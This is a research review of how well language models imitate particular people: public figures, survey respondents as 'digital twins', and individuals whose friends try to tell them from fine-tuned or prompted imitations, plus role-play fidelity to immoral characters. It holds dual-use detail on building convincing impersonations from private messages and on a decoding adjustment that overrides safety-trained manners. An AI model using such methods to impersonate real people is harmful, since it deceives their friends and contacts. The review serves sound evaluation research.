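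When older models are given only a person's name, software can easily tell their imitations from the originals. *Decoding AI Authorship* (Alsadhan, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on poems in the style of Whitman and Wordsworth and tweets in the style of Trump and Obama. The imitations were easy to detect mainly because they were more predictable to another language model. Going by the published word counts, 3,000 real Trump tweets contain about 5,100 different words, while each model's 3,000 imitations contain between 600 and 1,400. The imitations covered only economics and healthcare, which must account for part of the gap.

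### Imitating politicians

Imitations convince people more easily than they convince software. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, used questions from *Question Time*, a BBC television debate in which a panel answers the audience. GPT-4 Turbo, already an old model, imitated 112 panellists, about half of them politicians, using only the first paragraph of each panellist's Wikipedia article. A representative sample of 948 British adults rated 520 real answers and 520 imitations without being told beforehand that a machine had written any of them.

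The participants rated the imitations as more likely than the real answers to have come from the panellist. The difference was large when they saw one answer at a time and small when they saw both side by side. They gave lower ratings to real answers that the researchers had attributed to the wrong panellist, so they weren't just accepting everything.

Participants rated the imitations as authentic, but judged about half of them to differ in content from what the panellist had said. The researchers examined 50 of those and found that 13 took a different position, which suggests that about 13% of all the imitations did. In another 14, GPT-4 Turbo answered a question that the panellist had dodged. Participants rated the imitations as more relevant than the panellists' answers, but an accurate imitation of an evasive politician would be evasive too. Panellists also often used phrases such as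 "I think", which rarely appeared in the imitations, but this didn't lower the authenticity ratings.

The experiment didn't test interviews, so it can't show whether they would have brought the imitations closer to the panellists' real positions. It does show that a one-paragraph description, together with whatever GPT-4 Turbo had learned in training, is enough to satisfy viewers.

The participants were mostly strangers to the person imitated, but in a field experiment at one firm, Choudhury (2024) tested employees on their own chief executive, using a model trained on the executive's past communications. The employees identified the AI's answers 59% of the time, somewhat better than chance. However, official messages to staff tend to be formal and careful, which probably makes a chief executive easier to imitate at work than among friends.

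## For ordinary people, how much do interviews and survey answers add?

GPT-4.1 answered most questions about the public figures in InterviewSim correctly from their names alone. It can't do this for a retired bus driver who takes part in a survey, so an imitation of him can draw only on data about him and on stereotype, meaning what the model would predict for anyone of the same age, sex, race and politics. Researchers can measure how much each contributes because the driver can answer the same survey questions as his imitation.

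### A two-hour interview

The 1,052 Americans in the study by Park and colleagues each first talked with an AI voice interviewer for about two hours. The interviewer followed a script written by a separate research project, which covered life story, family, work, money, health, religion and politics, and added its own follow-up questions. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. They then answered the General Social Survey and a Big Five questionnaire, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

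For each person, the researchers tried five sets of data in the prompt. The demographic facts were ideology, party, race, gender and age. The survey answers in the prompt never included the one the model had to predict. The original analysis used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the late-2026 revision repeats it with Claude Opus 5.5. For each set of data, the table below gives the share of 150 survey questions on which the model chose exactly the participant's answer, with normalised accuracy in brackets.

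| In the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 56.2% (0.71) | 60.4% (0.77) |
| Paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 56.2% (0.71) | 59.7% (0.76) |
| Survey answers | 64.9% (0.82) | 69.3% (0.88) |
| Interview transcript | 65.6% (0.83) | 69.4% (0.88) |
| Interview transcript and survey answers | 68.3% (0.86) | 72.8% (0.92) |

With demographic facts alone, Opus 5.5 barely beat the 59.3% that comes from giving everyone the most common answer, and GPT-4o fell short of it. The self-written paragraph was no better. With the interview, Opus 5.5 closed half the gap between that baseline and the 79.5% at which participants repeat their own answers. Adding the survey answers raised this to two thirds.

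Scores in every row were 3.5 to 4.5 points higher with the newer model, so the interview's lead over demographic facts stayed at about 9 points. Opus 5.5 is evidently better at guessing how Americans answer surveys, but the interviews helped it no more than they helped GPT-4o.

Neither the interviews nor the survey answers helped predict choices in the economic games, in which players decide, for example, how much of a sum to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, Opus 5.5's predictions were off by 0.27 on average with demographic facts and by 0.29 with everything in the prompt. Predicting the average choice for everyone gives an error of 0.28, and participants who repeated the games differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. No transcript included a statement of how the person would play, and in another check, Opus 5.5 found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases.

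Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, after collecting the data. The researchers haven't published the transcripts, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews revealed.

### Why the headline figure keeps changing

Others usually quote a normalised accuracy of 0.85 for interviews, from this study's 2024 preprint. Brunet still used that figure in August 2026, compared it with about 0.70 for demographic facts, and treated the 15-point difference as the best available estimate of how much an interview adds. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) quotes 0.83 for interviews, 0.86 with survey answers added, and 0.74 for demographic facts.

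The fall from 0.85 to 0.83 probably comes from the choice of questions. Park and colleagues removed 27 of the survey's 177 questions from the test because they nearly repeated interview questions, such as one about the person's highest degree, and a model with the transcript could look up the answers. Opus 5.5 with the interview scores 72.4% on all 177 questions and 69.4% on the remaining 150.

The 0.74 for demographic facts seems to come from a mistake. Earlier versions reported a run that gave GPT-4o the participants' answers to about 18 background questions, but not their ideology, party or age. That run scored 57.9%, while the prompt the researchers described scores 56.2%, or 0.71 after normalisation. The newest figures, 0.88 for interviews and 0.77 for demographic facts, are higher because the model changed. On either model, interviews score 0.11 or 0.12 higher than demographic facts,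 not 0.15.

### Five hundred answers and little gain

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* reports a much less encouraging test. The researchers ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the Americans whose answers make up the 500-question dataset, Twin-2K-500, and registered 164 outcomes in advance, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. GPT-4.1 then answered as each participant, with all of that person's earlier answers in the prompt.

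Accuracy in the next table gives partial credit for near misses, unlike the exact matches counted for the General Social Survey.

| In the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier survey answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of answers about personality, reasoning and economic preferences raised accuracy by 0.002 over demographic facts, which is indistinguishable from no gain. They did help the model rank people, raising the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197, but at that level the model's answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people.

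Changing the model didn't help much. The researchers also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500. The best correlation, 0.232, came from plain GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to zero.

### The five distortions

The same researchers looked for patterns in the errors and named five.

The twins' answers were less spread out than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was closer to the answer of a model that knew nothing about the person (0.175 away on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the real person's answer (0.252 away).

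Stereotyping means relying on demographic facts when better information is available. The answers of twins with full data were only 0.132 away from those of twins that had just the 14 facts. This comparison probably overstates the problem, because both sets of answers come from GPT-4.1 and share its tendencies, while a real person's answers also vary from day to day in ways no twin could match. The two kinds of twin were also nearly equally accurate, which is better evidence of stereotyping.

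Some people get better twins than others because of representation bias. Accuracy was higher for participants with more education and income, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.

The twins also showed ideological bias. Compared with the people they imitated, they were more trusting of others, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring.

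Hyper-rationality means that the twins' answers showed more knowledge and better reasoning than people's. The twins tended to answer perfectly when a question had a correct answer. They also didn't show the attraction and compromise effects, in which adding a third option changes how people choose between the first two. They did show people's preference for the default option in a classic experiment, but not in a newly designed one. The classic experiment was probably described in GPT-4.1's training data, so matching its result isn't evidence that the twins choose as people do.

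Park and colleagues ran similar checks on their own simulations with Opus 5.5.

| Check | Demographic facts | Interview and survey answers | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to participants' | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Agreement with a model told nothing about the person | 75% | 64% | not applicable |
| Agreement with the person | 61% | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy gap between education groups (points) | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
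| Pull towards the highest-earning choice in the games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

The interview and survey answers reduced the first three distortions. With only a self-written paragraph, the simulations agreed with a demographic stereotype 15.6 points more often than with the person. With the interview and survey answers, they agreed with the person 3.6 points more often than with the stereotype. The researchers found almost no lean towards liberal or conservative answers in either version, but they didn't test for the trust in technology that the 19 studies had found. Hyper-rationality in the games didn't change.

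### Why the two studies disagree

One reason is the scoring. The 0.86 that Park and colleagues report for personality is a correlation across one person's traits, while the 19 studies give correlations across people. Park and colleagues' supplement also gives correlations across people, which for GPT-4o with interviews were 0.48 for Big Five traits and 0.09 for the economic games. For Opus 5.5 with interviews and survey answers, the correlation on survey questions with ordered answers was 0.64, compared with 0.76 for participants' own retest. The type of correlation used for the survey questions tends to run higher than the ordinary kind, but not by enough to explain the gap between 0.64 and 0.197.

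Most of the remaining difference between the studies probably comes from the questions they asked. The General Social Survey asks what people believe and how they live, and the interview covers the same subjects. Many of the 19 studies asked people to react to something they had never seen before. The closest equivalent in the interview study is the economic games, where the interviews added nothing. Even within the 19 studies, results depended on how closely an outcome resembled the data. On a question about feeling a lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographic facts to 0.555 with the full set of answers, presumably because the personality tests had asked something similar.

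The baselines also differ. One study compared its twins with a prompt of 14 demographic facts, including income, religion and education, while the other used five. A fuller baseline leaves less for the rest of the data to add.

*Synthetic Personalities* supports the explanation based on the questions. The researchers had three open-weight models answer as 500 respondents to the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984. Each prompt contained up to 766 of one person's answers, and the models predicted another 183. The best correlation across people was 0.590, three times as high as in the 19 studies, which also calculated correlation across people. Giving the models all the answers instead of demographic facts raised the correlation by 0.22 on average and accuracy by 5.2 points.

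They suggest that the German panel reveals more about an individual per question than Twin-2K-500 does. The test was also easier because they divided the questions at random. For example, knowing that someone is retired partly answers several other questions about work.

The extra answers helped most with hard questions, which a model without data about the person usually got wrong. Accuracy rose by 8.6 points on the hardest third of questions and by 2.2 on the easiest third. A twin of someone with ordinary opinions therefore scores well without any personal data, and the data helps mainly where the person is unusual.

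### Does a transcript beat a questionnaire?

Only Park and colleagues have both kinds of data for the same people and the same questions. The results were nearly the same, 69.4% for the interview and 69.3% for the survey answers. The survey answers took participants less time, since the median for all the surveys, games and experiments together was 55 minutes.

Survey answers match an interview only when they cover questions closely related to the one being predicted. For example, a model predicting someone's view of premarital sex could see their view of sex between teenagers. In an earlier test on 100 participants, the researchers removed the whole section of the survey that contained the target question. GPT-4o's accuracy with survey answers fell from 64.3% to 60.2%, while its accuracy with the interview was 64.0%.

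Some of what people said in the interviews was also closely related to the survey questions. For 200 participants, Opus 5.5 read the transcripts and judged that they stated the answer to 10.5% of the survey questions and either stated or implied it for 41.4%. One participant mentioned having been on disability benefits for about 17 years, which almost certainly means that person has no supervisor. The transcripts covered about 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour, but only about a quarter of those about political and moral attitudes. Accordingly, interviews did better on background, work and religion, and survey answers did better on attitudes. Survey answers also came closer to people's Big Five scores, with an average error of 0.49 points on a five-point scale, against 0.57 for interviews. Combining the two sources added more than three points because they complement each other.

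Survey answers have another advantage when other people have already answered the target question, because a model can learn from those people how answers go together. Decision trees, an ordinary statistical method, did this and reached 72.6% from demographic facts and survey answers alone, the same as Opus 5.5 with the transcript included. Fine-tuning on other participants' interviews and answers raised Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, from 69.0% to 75.2%. When given only demographic facts, the fine-tuned model reached 62.2%, so training on other people did not replace data on the individual.

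The participants' own wording contributed very little. When a model condensed each transcript into bullet points, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Deleting a random 80% of the transcript lowered it to 67.1%, so a fifth of the interview gave about three quarters of the improvement over demographic facts, which scored 60.4%. For predicting survey answers, an interview therefore works as description data. The wording might still matter in conversation, but as Brunet points out, this test doesn't require anyone to talk to the imitation and believe it is the person.

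The form of survey data matters more, at least for some models. *Synthetic Personalities* gave models the same answers either as a prose summary or as question-and-answer turns in a chat. Chat turns raised accuracy by 7.2 points for Ministral 3 and 6.2 for Gemma 4, but by only 0.8 for Qwen 3, which could be chance. The turns are still description data, but they keep exact answers that a summary makes vaguer. For example, one woman said that a statement about getting annoyed did "not apply at all", the lowest point on a six-point scale, and the summary said only that she doesn't get annoyed. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, however, a summary a tenth as long as the full answers did about as well. That summary kept the test scores and showed how each person ranked against others.

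A better interviewer doesn't necessarily produce a better twin either. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, interviewed homeowners about buying windows and doors. 154 homeowners answered fixed questions aloud, and 139 talked to an AI interviewer that asked follow-up questions. The second group said an average of 952 words, compared with 609 for the first. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then predicted how each person had rated two mail adverts and two commercials that the interviews hadn't mentioned.

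With demographic facts, accuracy was 0.726 for the first group and 0.731 for the second. Adding the interview raised it to 0.742 and 0.743, so the follow-up questions made no difference. Both gains were small, and the second group's could be due to chance. Some of the gain may also come from the person's answers to questionnaires on traits such as price consciousness, which the fuller prompts included.

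Deng and colleagues got a larger gain from a single relevant example. When they added the person's ratings of and comments on the other advert of the same type, accuracy in the second group rose from 0.743 to 0.787. This gain was more than three times what the interview and questionnaires had added. One reaction probably shows the model how generously a person rates, which talk about windows doesn't reveal. Even when the prompt also contained the person's explanation of the ratings the model had to predict, accuracy reached only 0.815.

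## Can a model built from someone's messages pass for them among friends?

Unlike survey answers, private messages make it possible to test whether an imitation would convince the target's friends, because the people the target wrote to know the target well enough to judge.

Three studies have tried to make a model built from someone's messages pass for them among friends. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) imitated 12 people, and *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) imitated one volunteer. Wellyanto and colleagues imitated their lead author in the Personal Imitation Game, in which a player has to tell a friend from an impostor.

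| | Shi and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Wellyanto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 114 people who knew the target | 7 acquaintances and 5 strangers | 20 friends |
| Task | Chat for 3 minutes with one partner, then decide if it was the person or an AI | Rank six written answers to the same question | Chat for up to 10 minutes with two partners, then pick the friend |
| Models | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned; GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned, prompted or both | Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted |

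### Three minutes with a friend or a model

In the *IMPersona* experiment, a participant spent three minutes exchanging messages on a given topic with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person. The researchers matched the model's speed to the person's typing speed. The participant then rated the partner from 1 ("definitely AI") to 7 ("definitely human") and learned which it was before the next chat. Some topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, needed little personal knowledge, while others, such as a favourite holiday, required it.

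The main imitations were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one for each person, fine-tuned with LoRA on that person's messages to people who had agreed to let the messages be used. The full training sets averaged about 13,000 replies per person.

Chatting about holidays also requires facts, so a language model condensed old conversations into dated notes, merged related notes, and summarised the results as broad themes. During a chat, another model picked the relevant themes, found the notes behind them, and passed on up to seven of those notes. One note records that the person was applying for an internship and had friends at the office. These notes are description data, although a model derived them from dialogue.

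GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were not fine-tuned, but had the same kind of memory and one sample conversation in the prompt. In the table, the pass rate is the share of chats in which the participant took the partner for the real person. The last two columns give average ratings out of 7.

| Partner | Pass rate | General topics | Personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5.4% | 2.33 | 1.82 |
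| o1, prompted | 12.5% | 1.77 | 2.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25.0% | 2.79 | 3.06 |
| Llama, 500 examples, with memory | 25.4% | 3.08 | 2.53 |
| Llama, 4,000 examples, with memory | 35.1% | 2.81 | 4.11 |
| Llama, full set, no memory | 42.1% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| Llama, full set, with memory | 44.4% | 3.19 | 4.17 |
| The real person | 70.5% | 4.39 | 5.05 |

Participants mistook the real person for an AI in 29% of chats, presumably because they knew that some partners were models. A perfect imitation would therefore pass about 70% of the time. At these rates, a judge who chatted equally often with the real person and the best Llama model would be right 63% of the time. On Brunet's proposed scale, where 0 means guessing and 1 means never being wrong, the judge's advantage would be 0.26 against that Llama model and 0.46 against the prompted Claude.

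Memory hardly changed the overall pass rate, and the standard error on each figure is nearly 5 points. Ratings rose on personal topics and fell on general ones, but neither change is large enough to rule out chance. Shi and colleagues also saw models force remembered details into chats where they didn't belong. The paper's table has an inconsistency, which is another reason not to read much into small gaps. It lists 93 chats and a 42.1% pass rate for the Llama model without memory, but no whole number of passes out of 93 gives that rate.

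### Are 500 examples enough?

Shi and colleagues report that models tuned on only 500 examples could outperform the best prompted models. This held against GPT-4o and o1, but the lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 4 points on each figure. Tuning a small model on 500 replies cost less than $5 in computing and brought it level with Claude, but friends caught both three times out of four. Fooling friends 44% of the time required tuning on the full set.

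For the three versions with memory, the extra data also raised ratings on personal topics, from 2.53 to 4.11 and 4.17, while ratings on general topics showed no trend (3.08, 2.81 and 3.19). If more messages mainly taught the model a person's style, the gain should have appeared on general topics, where style counts most. Perhaps the better-trained models were better at working the notes into a natural reply, but the experiment can't confirm this.

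*Cheap and Effective Personalization of Foundation Language Models* (Nicolicioiu et al., 2025) reports that even fewer messages, under 100 emails, are enough for a convincing imitation. Email is probably easier to imitate than chat. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested prompted models on more than 400 everyday authors and found that the models could approximate a person's style in news and email but struggled with informal blogs and forums.

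The claim that prompting performs poorly also needs checking. Shi and colleagues describe all their models as having comparable access to the person's messages, but the models got very different amounts of text showing the person's style. The full training sets contained roughly 256,000 tokens of the person's own replies, while a prompted model saw one hand-picked conversation of 15 to 38 messages, some of them from the other speaker. The experiment shows that one short sample wasn't enough for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not how Claude would have done with several thousand messages.

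Longer samples might not solve the problem. *Catch Me If You Can?* also varied the number of examples in the prompt and still found clear limits. Not all of the prompted models' mistakes came from a lack of examples, either. Claude picked up abbreviations, casual phrasing and emojis from the single conversation it was given, but its replies were far too enthusiastic. GPT-4o and o1 wrote polished replies that didn't sound like a friend's.

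### Strangers and acquaintances

In *IMPersona*, the only participant characteristics that significantly predicted accuracy in spotting a model were how often they texted the target and how much experience they had with AI. Emotional closeness didn't make them better at it. Friends and even siblings had trouble if they rarely exchanged messages with the target.

The most reliable way to identify a model was to ask about something recent or local, such as the Super Bowl halftime show or where the friend was at that moment. Asking "Are you AI?" didn't work because the models stayed in character. An unfamiliar fact didn't always reveal the model. One Llama model without memory said it had bought and sold a 4K camera and photographed friends. The participant replied that they'd had no idea, but still rated the partner 6 out of 7.

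Guo and colleagues compared acquaintances with strangers directly. Their volunteer contributed more than ten years of private messages, 72,652 in all, and answered 60 questions. Half were everyday questions, such as what news the volunteer had seen recently, and half were about lasting opinions and preferences. Five versions of Qwen2.5-7B answered the same questions:

- one fine-tuned on the messages
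- one that retrieved past messages
- one that used a more elaborate memory system
- two that combined fine-tuning with retrieval or with the memory system

The judges ranked all six answers by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. The seven acquaintances had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and none was an immediate relative. The five strangers had only a basic profile of the volunteer, covering work, education and demographics.

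The strangers preferred the imitations, and the untuned model with the memory system significantly beat the volunteer's own answers (p = 0.00000005). Acquaintances ranked the volunteer's own answers first more often than any imitation's, with a significant lead over the best imitation (p = 0.006).

The strangers probably preferred fuller, friendlier answers. When asked about life in big and small cities, the volunteer answered in two sentences, choosing big cities and giving a reason. The untuned model with retrieval weighed both sides and asked the question back, as a chat assistant would.

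Twelve judges and one volunteer are a small basis for a general rule, and the significance tests treat every comparison as independent, although the same few people made all of them. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. British viewers accepted imitated panellists as authentic in the study by Herbold and colleagues, while employees did somewhat better than chance at recognising their own chief executive.

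Giving strangers more to read may not help them much in spotting an imitation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained Qwen3-8B to imitate people who had posted on Reddit or chatted with AI assistants. During training, a larger model compared each reply with the person's real one, and Qwen received a higher reward the harder the two were to tell apart. The researchers then recruited 360 people online, who read some of a person's earlier messages and tried to pick the real reply from a pair. They did no better than guessing, choosing the model's reply 57% of the time for the assistant chats and 50% for Reddit.

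### Does training carry style and retrieval carry opinions?

In the acquaintances' rankings of Guo and colleagues' methods, fine-tuning beat retrieval alone in 60.8% of comparisons. Fine-tuning with retrieval, where the model also looks up some of the messages it was trained on, beat fine-tuning alone in 61.4%.

Guo and colleagues explain this by saying that fine-tuning helped most on everyday questions, where tone and brevity matter, while retrieval and memory helped more on opinions. This agrees with InterviewSim, where a model trained on a public figure's interviews matched their personality better but contradicted the record more often. Guo and colleagues' evidence for the difference between question types is a chart of first-place choices, without a significance test.

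One of the paper's examples slightly undermines the explanation. Asked about favorite films and television, the fine-tuned model answered with mysteries and science fiction. The untuned model with retrieval answered with action and fantasy, and named *The Lord of the Rings*. The model with both fine-tuning and retrieval answered with science fiction, such as *Interstellar*. The paper presents the retrieval model's answer as the one grounded in the volunteer's history, yet the combined model didn't repeat it. Because the paper doesn't print the volunteer's own answer, readers can judge which model sounded more natural but not which one matched the volunteer's taste.

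The researchers also tested how many years of messages to use by giving the model that combined fine-tuning with the memory system only the latest year, then the latest two, and so on up to ten. Word overlap with the volunteer's answers improved until about eight years, then levelled off and fell slightly. They suggest that old messages may dilute the signal from recent ones. No friends judged this comparison, and word overlap can't show whether they would have noticed a difference between three years of messages and eight.

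### A friend, an impostor and a 31,000-token prompt

Wellyanto and colleagues did no fine-tuning and put far more of the person into the prompt. Their lead author's archive held 434,085 messages from six platforms, written between 2013 and 2024. For every reply, a search program picked the 50 passages closest to the current chat. Gemini 1.5 Pro then read a prompt with these parts:

| Part of the prompt | Tokens (approx.) | Kind of data |
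|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1,500 | Neither |
| Current chat, topic and time left | 130 | Neither |
| Personality scores, put into words | 400 | Description |
| Profile of writing habits | 600 | Description |
| Autobiography | 3,300 | Description |
| Retrieved messages | 25,000 | Dialogue |

Ten pairs of the author's friends played, all men who had known him for 6.5 years on average. In the opening round, one friend judged while the other pretended to be the author. The judge believed the third player was the author, but it was the system. The judges picked the system as the real author in 7 of 10 games.

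In the final round, each of the 20 friends chatted separately with the author and the system, believing that the second player was the other friend. They picked the author 13 times and the system 7 times. Nobody had told them an AI was involved, but when asked afterwards, 6 of the 20 said they had suspected one. The *IMPersona* participants, by contrast, knew they were looking for a machine.

Neither result differs significantly from chance. A fair coin tossed ten times comes up heads seven or more times in 176 of the 1,024 sequences, or 17%. Including equally lopsided results in the other direction gives p = 0.34. The same calculation for 13 out of 20 gives p = 0.26. To reach the usual 5% threshold, judges would have had to choose the system in at least 9 of the 10 opening games, or the author in at least 15 of the 20 final ones.

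The final round had too few games to show whether friends can tell the imitation from the author. The 95% interval for how often they recognise him runs from 43% to 82%, so they could be guessing or they could be right four times out of five. If the true rate were 65%, a study would need roughly 90 games to have a good chance of distinguishing it from guessing.

On Brunet's scale, 13 out of 20 is an advantage of 0.30, close to the 0.26 for the best fine-tuned Llama and well below the 0.46 for the prompted Claude. This doesn't establish that a prompt with enough messages can replace fine-tuning, because the interval around 0.30 includes both other figures, and the two tests differ in length and in what the judges knew.

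The system always played against the author first and the impostor last, so the opponent alone may not explain its change from 7 out of 10 to 7 out of 20. By the last round, the friends had read some of its messages, and half of them had impersonated the author for a game. The author also had to answer two chats at once, while a separate copy of the system handled each game.

### What friends noticed

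Five of the seven friends who chose the system over the author gave his writing style as a reason. Others thought the system exaggerated his habits, citing too many emojis, the same laughing and sweating faces in a row, and three messages built around "Yo bruh". One friend said the author does write "let's gooooo", but usually near the end of a conversation, and the system used it much too early.

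Friends also noticed that some of the author's usual behaviour was missing. One said that he would have been more proactive, and another became suspicious after calling the other player incompetent and getting no reply, because the author would have pushed back. Several noticed messages that repeated earlier points or answered everybody at once in a tidy summary.

The system seldom invented facts, but it also rarely used the ones it had. When the author mentioned New Orleans, a friend recognised him at once because they had been there for a bachelor party. The system was given the same exchange and did not make the connection. In another game, it mentioned the Temple of Dendur, an Egyptian temple in a New York museum. The friend had to look it up and wondered whether the author had ever been to New York.

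The fine-tuned models in *IMPersona* made a different kind of mistake, changing the subject abruptly or contradicting themselves within a few lines. When asked which class it used to skip, one Llama model said it had skipped an insane number of classes, then said it had skipped none, only homework. The participant still rated it 7 out of 7 for its attitude to humanities classes, so a friend can overlook a contradiction when the model sounds like the person.

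### Leaving out the description or the messages

None of the three studies shows how much of the imitation comes from description and how much from messages. A direct test would give friends three versions of the same imitation, one built from only the person's self-description, one from only his messages, and one from both. Wellyanto and colleagues say that their study lacks such a comparison, which would need friends who hadn't already met the system. They add that a prompt without the personal archive might account for much of their result. *IMPersona* comes closest by testing the full Llama model with and without notes, but the notes are summaries of the messages the model had trained on. Every version in the Individual Turing Test used the message archive.

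The only hints come from what Wellyanto and colleagues noticed while building their system. The author often writes "ok2", which is Indonesian slang. Despite all the messages, the model treated it as a typing error until the style profile explained it. Basic facts about his life rarely came up in his chats, so the autobiography had to supply them. The personality scores seemed the least useful and mainly offset the model's habitual politeness.

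The choice of messages also changed the character. An early version that used only the author's family chats on WhatsApp was polite and reserved, and one that used only Tinder messages was aggressively flirty. A model built from Joan Pettifer's texts to Callum would presumably be too gentle with Kieran.

All the models that friends judged date from 2024. Wang and colleagues ran something like the missing comparison on Qwen3-8B, but used a language model as the judge. They trained versions with the person's earlier messages, with a persona another model had written from them, and with both. All three scored about the same for sounding like the real person. The persona-only version was worse at matching what the person had said, and on Reddit the replies fitted the person and the conversation better when the messages were available. So a short description was enough to make the imitation sound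 right to a judge who didn't know the target, but the content depended more on the messages.

The same study suggests that a stronger general model isn't enough by itself. Prompted versions of GPT-5 and a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model sounded little more like the real person than plain Qwen3-8B did. They wrote long, hedged replies like an assistant's, and the small trained model beat them both.

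Descriptions may matter less once a model has been fine-tuned on a person's speech. *Point of Order* (2025), which studied models imitating speakers at civic meetings, found that models without fine-tuning needed a detailed profile to keep a speaker's identity. For fine-tuned models, the profile could be redundant or even slightly harmful. Uehara and Inaba found much the same with fictional characters.

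The newest model in any of these tests is GPT-5.6-terra. *Personalized Language Models for One-to-Many Private Communications* (Hong and Li, 2026) used it to write replies for eight people from the Enron email archive, then measured the average squared difference between each reply and the real one across 20 features of style.

| In the prompt | Style error |
|---|---|
| The incoming email and the correspondents' identities | 0.096 |
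| Plus up to three past exchanges | 0.051 |
| Plus a profile of the writer's wording and style, with a revision step | 0.043 |

Showing the model three past exchanges cut the error by almost half. Adding a revision step and a profile that a program calculated from the writer's emails reduced it by another 15%. Removing single parts of the full system made no statistically reliable difference, which is unsurprising with eight people. Giving the model the list of words that a writer favours with a different correspondent raised the error by less than 1%, perhaps because the past exchanges, which came from the right correspondent whenever possible, had already shown the model how the writer addresses that person. No human judges read the replies, and a match on 20 features of style doesn't establish that the recipients would have believed the writer wrote them.

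## Why does the imitation depart from the person?

Friends detected imitations built from private messages partly by their exaggerated habits, and survey-based imitations tended towards stereotypes of the person's demographic group. More data can fix errors caused by missing data. It helps much less when the prompt already contains the right facts but the model doesn't use them, and it can make the imitation worse.

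### An assistant's manners

Companies train chat models to behave helpfully, which can make it harder for the models to follow a profile. In January 2026, Jun and colleagues measured this effect on their 211 characters. Fame and profile format had made little difference, but the character's morality made a large one. GPT-4o rated each profile's morality from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted the 105 characters who scored 5 or lower as immoral. Five open models then played the characters in 18-turn scenes with three characters each, which GPT-4o scored out of 100 by CoSER's method. Scenes with two or three immoral characters scored 5.9 to 9.2 points lower than the others, a large gap given that the others averaged only 25 to 45.

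The researchers then reversed the morality of some profiles while keeping the characters' personal attributes. Making moral characters immoral lowered two models' scores by 20 and 22 points, while making immoral characters moral raised them by only 2 and 3. Part of the larger drop may come from the rewriting, since a reversed profile may be less coherent. Scores fell most when the immoral content was in a character's goals and values, and much less when it was in personality traits. A model should therefore imitate Joan Pettifer's dryness more easily than a wish to see a colleague sacked.

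To find out where the gap between the imitation and the person comes from, the paper compared two versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from successive stages of training. The earlier version had learned to follow instructions from examples. The later one had also gone through preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one in each pair more likely.

| OLMo 3.1 32B | Average, moral | Average, immoral | Character fidelity, moral | Character fidelity, immoral |
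|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 19.7 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| After preference training | 25.4 | 17.8 | 16.7 | 7.0 |

Preference training improved the scenes overall but nearly halved fidelity to immoral characters. The gap in the average score was 4.3 points before this training and 7.6 after it, so more than half of the final gap already existed. (The paper prints 4.53 for the first figure, but its own averages give 4.33.) Jun and colleagues suggest that immoral profiles may also be harder to play because they involve conflict and manipulation. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) also found that fidelity falls as characters become less moral, and attributes this to safety training.

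A longer description is unlikely to help, because the profiles already stated what the villains wanted. Telling Qwen3-8B more firmly to stay in character raised its score for immoral characters by 0.8 points and lowered its score for moral ones by 1.6. The researchers instead changed how the model chooses its words. For each word, it calculates probabilities twice, once from the full profile and once from a copy without the immoral fields. A program then combines the results:

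adjusted score = z_full + α(z_full − z_clean)

Here z is the logarithm of the word's probability, and α, which the researchers set to 1, sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose a rival asks a vengeful character for help. With the full profile, "gladly" scores −1 and "never" scores −2, so the model would agree politely. With the cleaned profile, the scores are −0.5 and −4. The adjustment changes the scores to −1.5 for "gladly" and 0 for "never", so the model refuses.

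This method raised Qwen3-8B's fidelity to immoral characters from 6.4 to 14.4 and Mistral Small's from 15.8 to 24.4, while the average score for moral characters rose for Qwen and fell by less than a point for Mistral. A safety filter flagged more lines than before, but still under 0.7%. The method has been tested on only these two models, and it needs access to a model's word probabilities, which companies rarely provide in full. The study didn't include dialogue. Fine-tuning on the person's own text removed much of the assistant's manner in the experiments on authors and on friends' messages.

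### Drift over a conversation

A model that starts in character may not stay in character. *Persistent Personas?*, from December 2025, tested seven models playing eight fictional characters, including Michael Scott from *The Office* and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. In one set of conversations the user asked the characters about themselves, and in the other the user asked for help with ordinary tasks such as recipes and travel plans.

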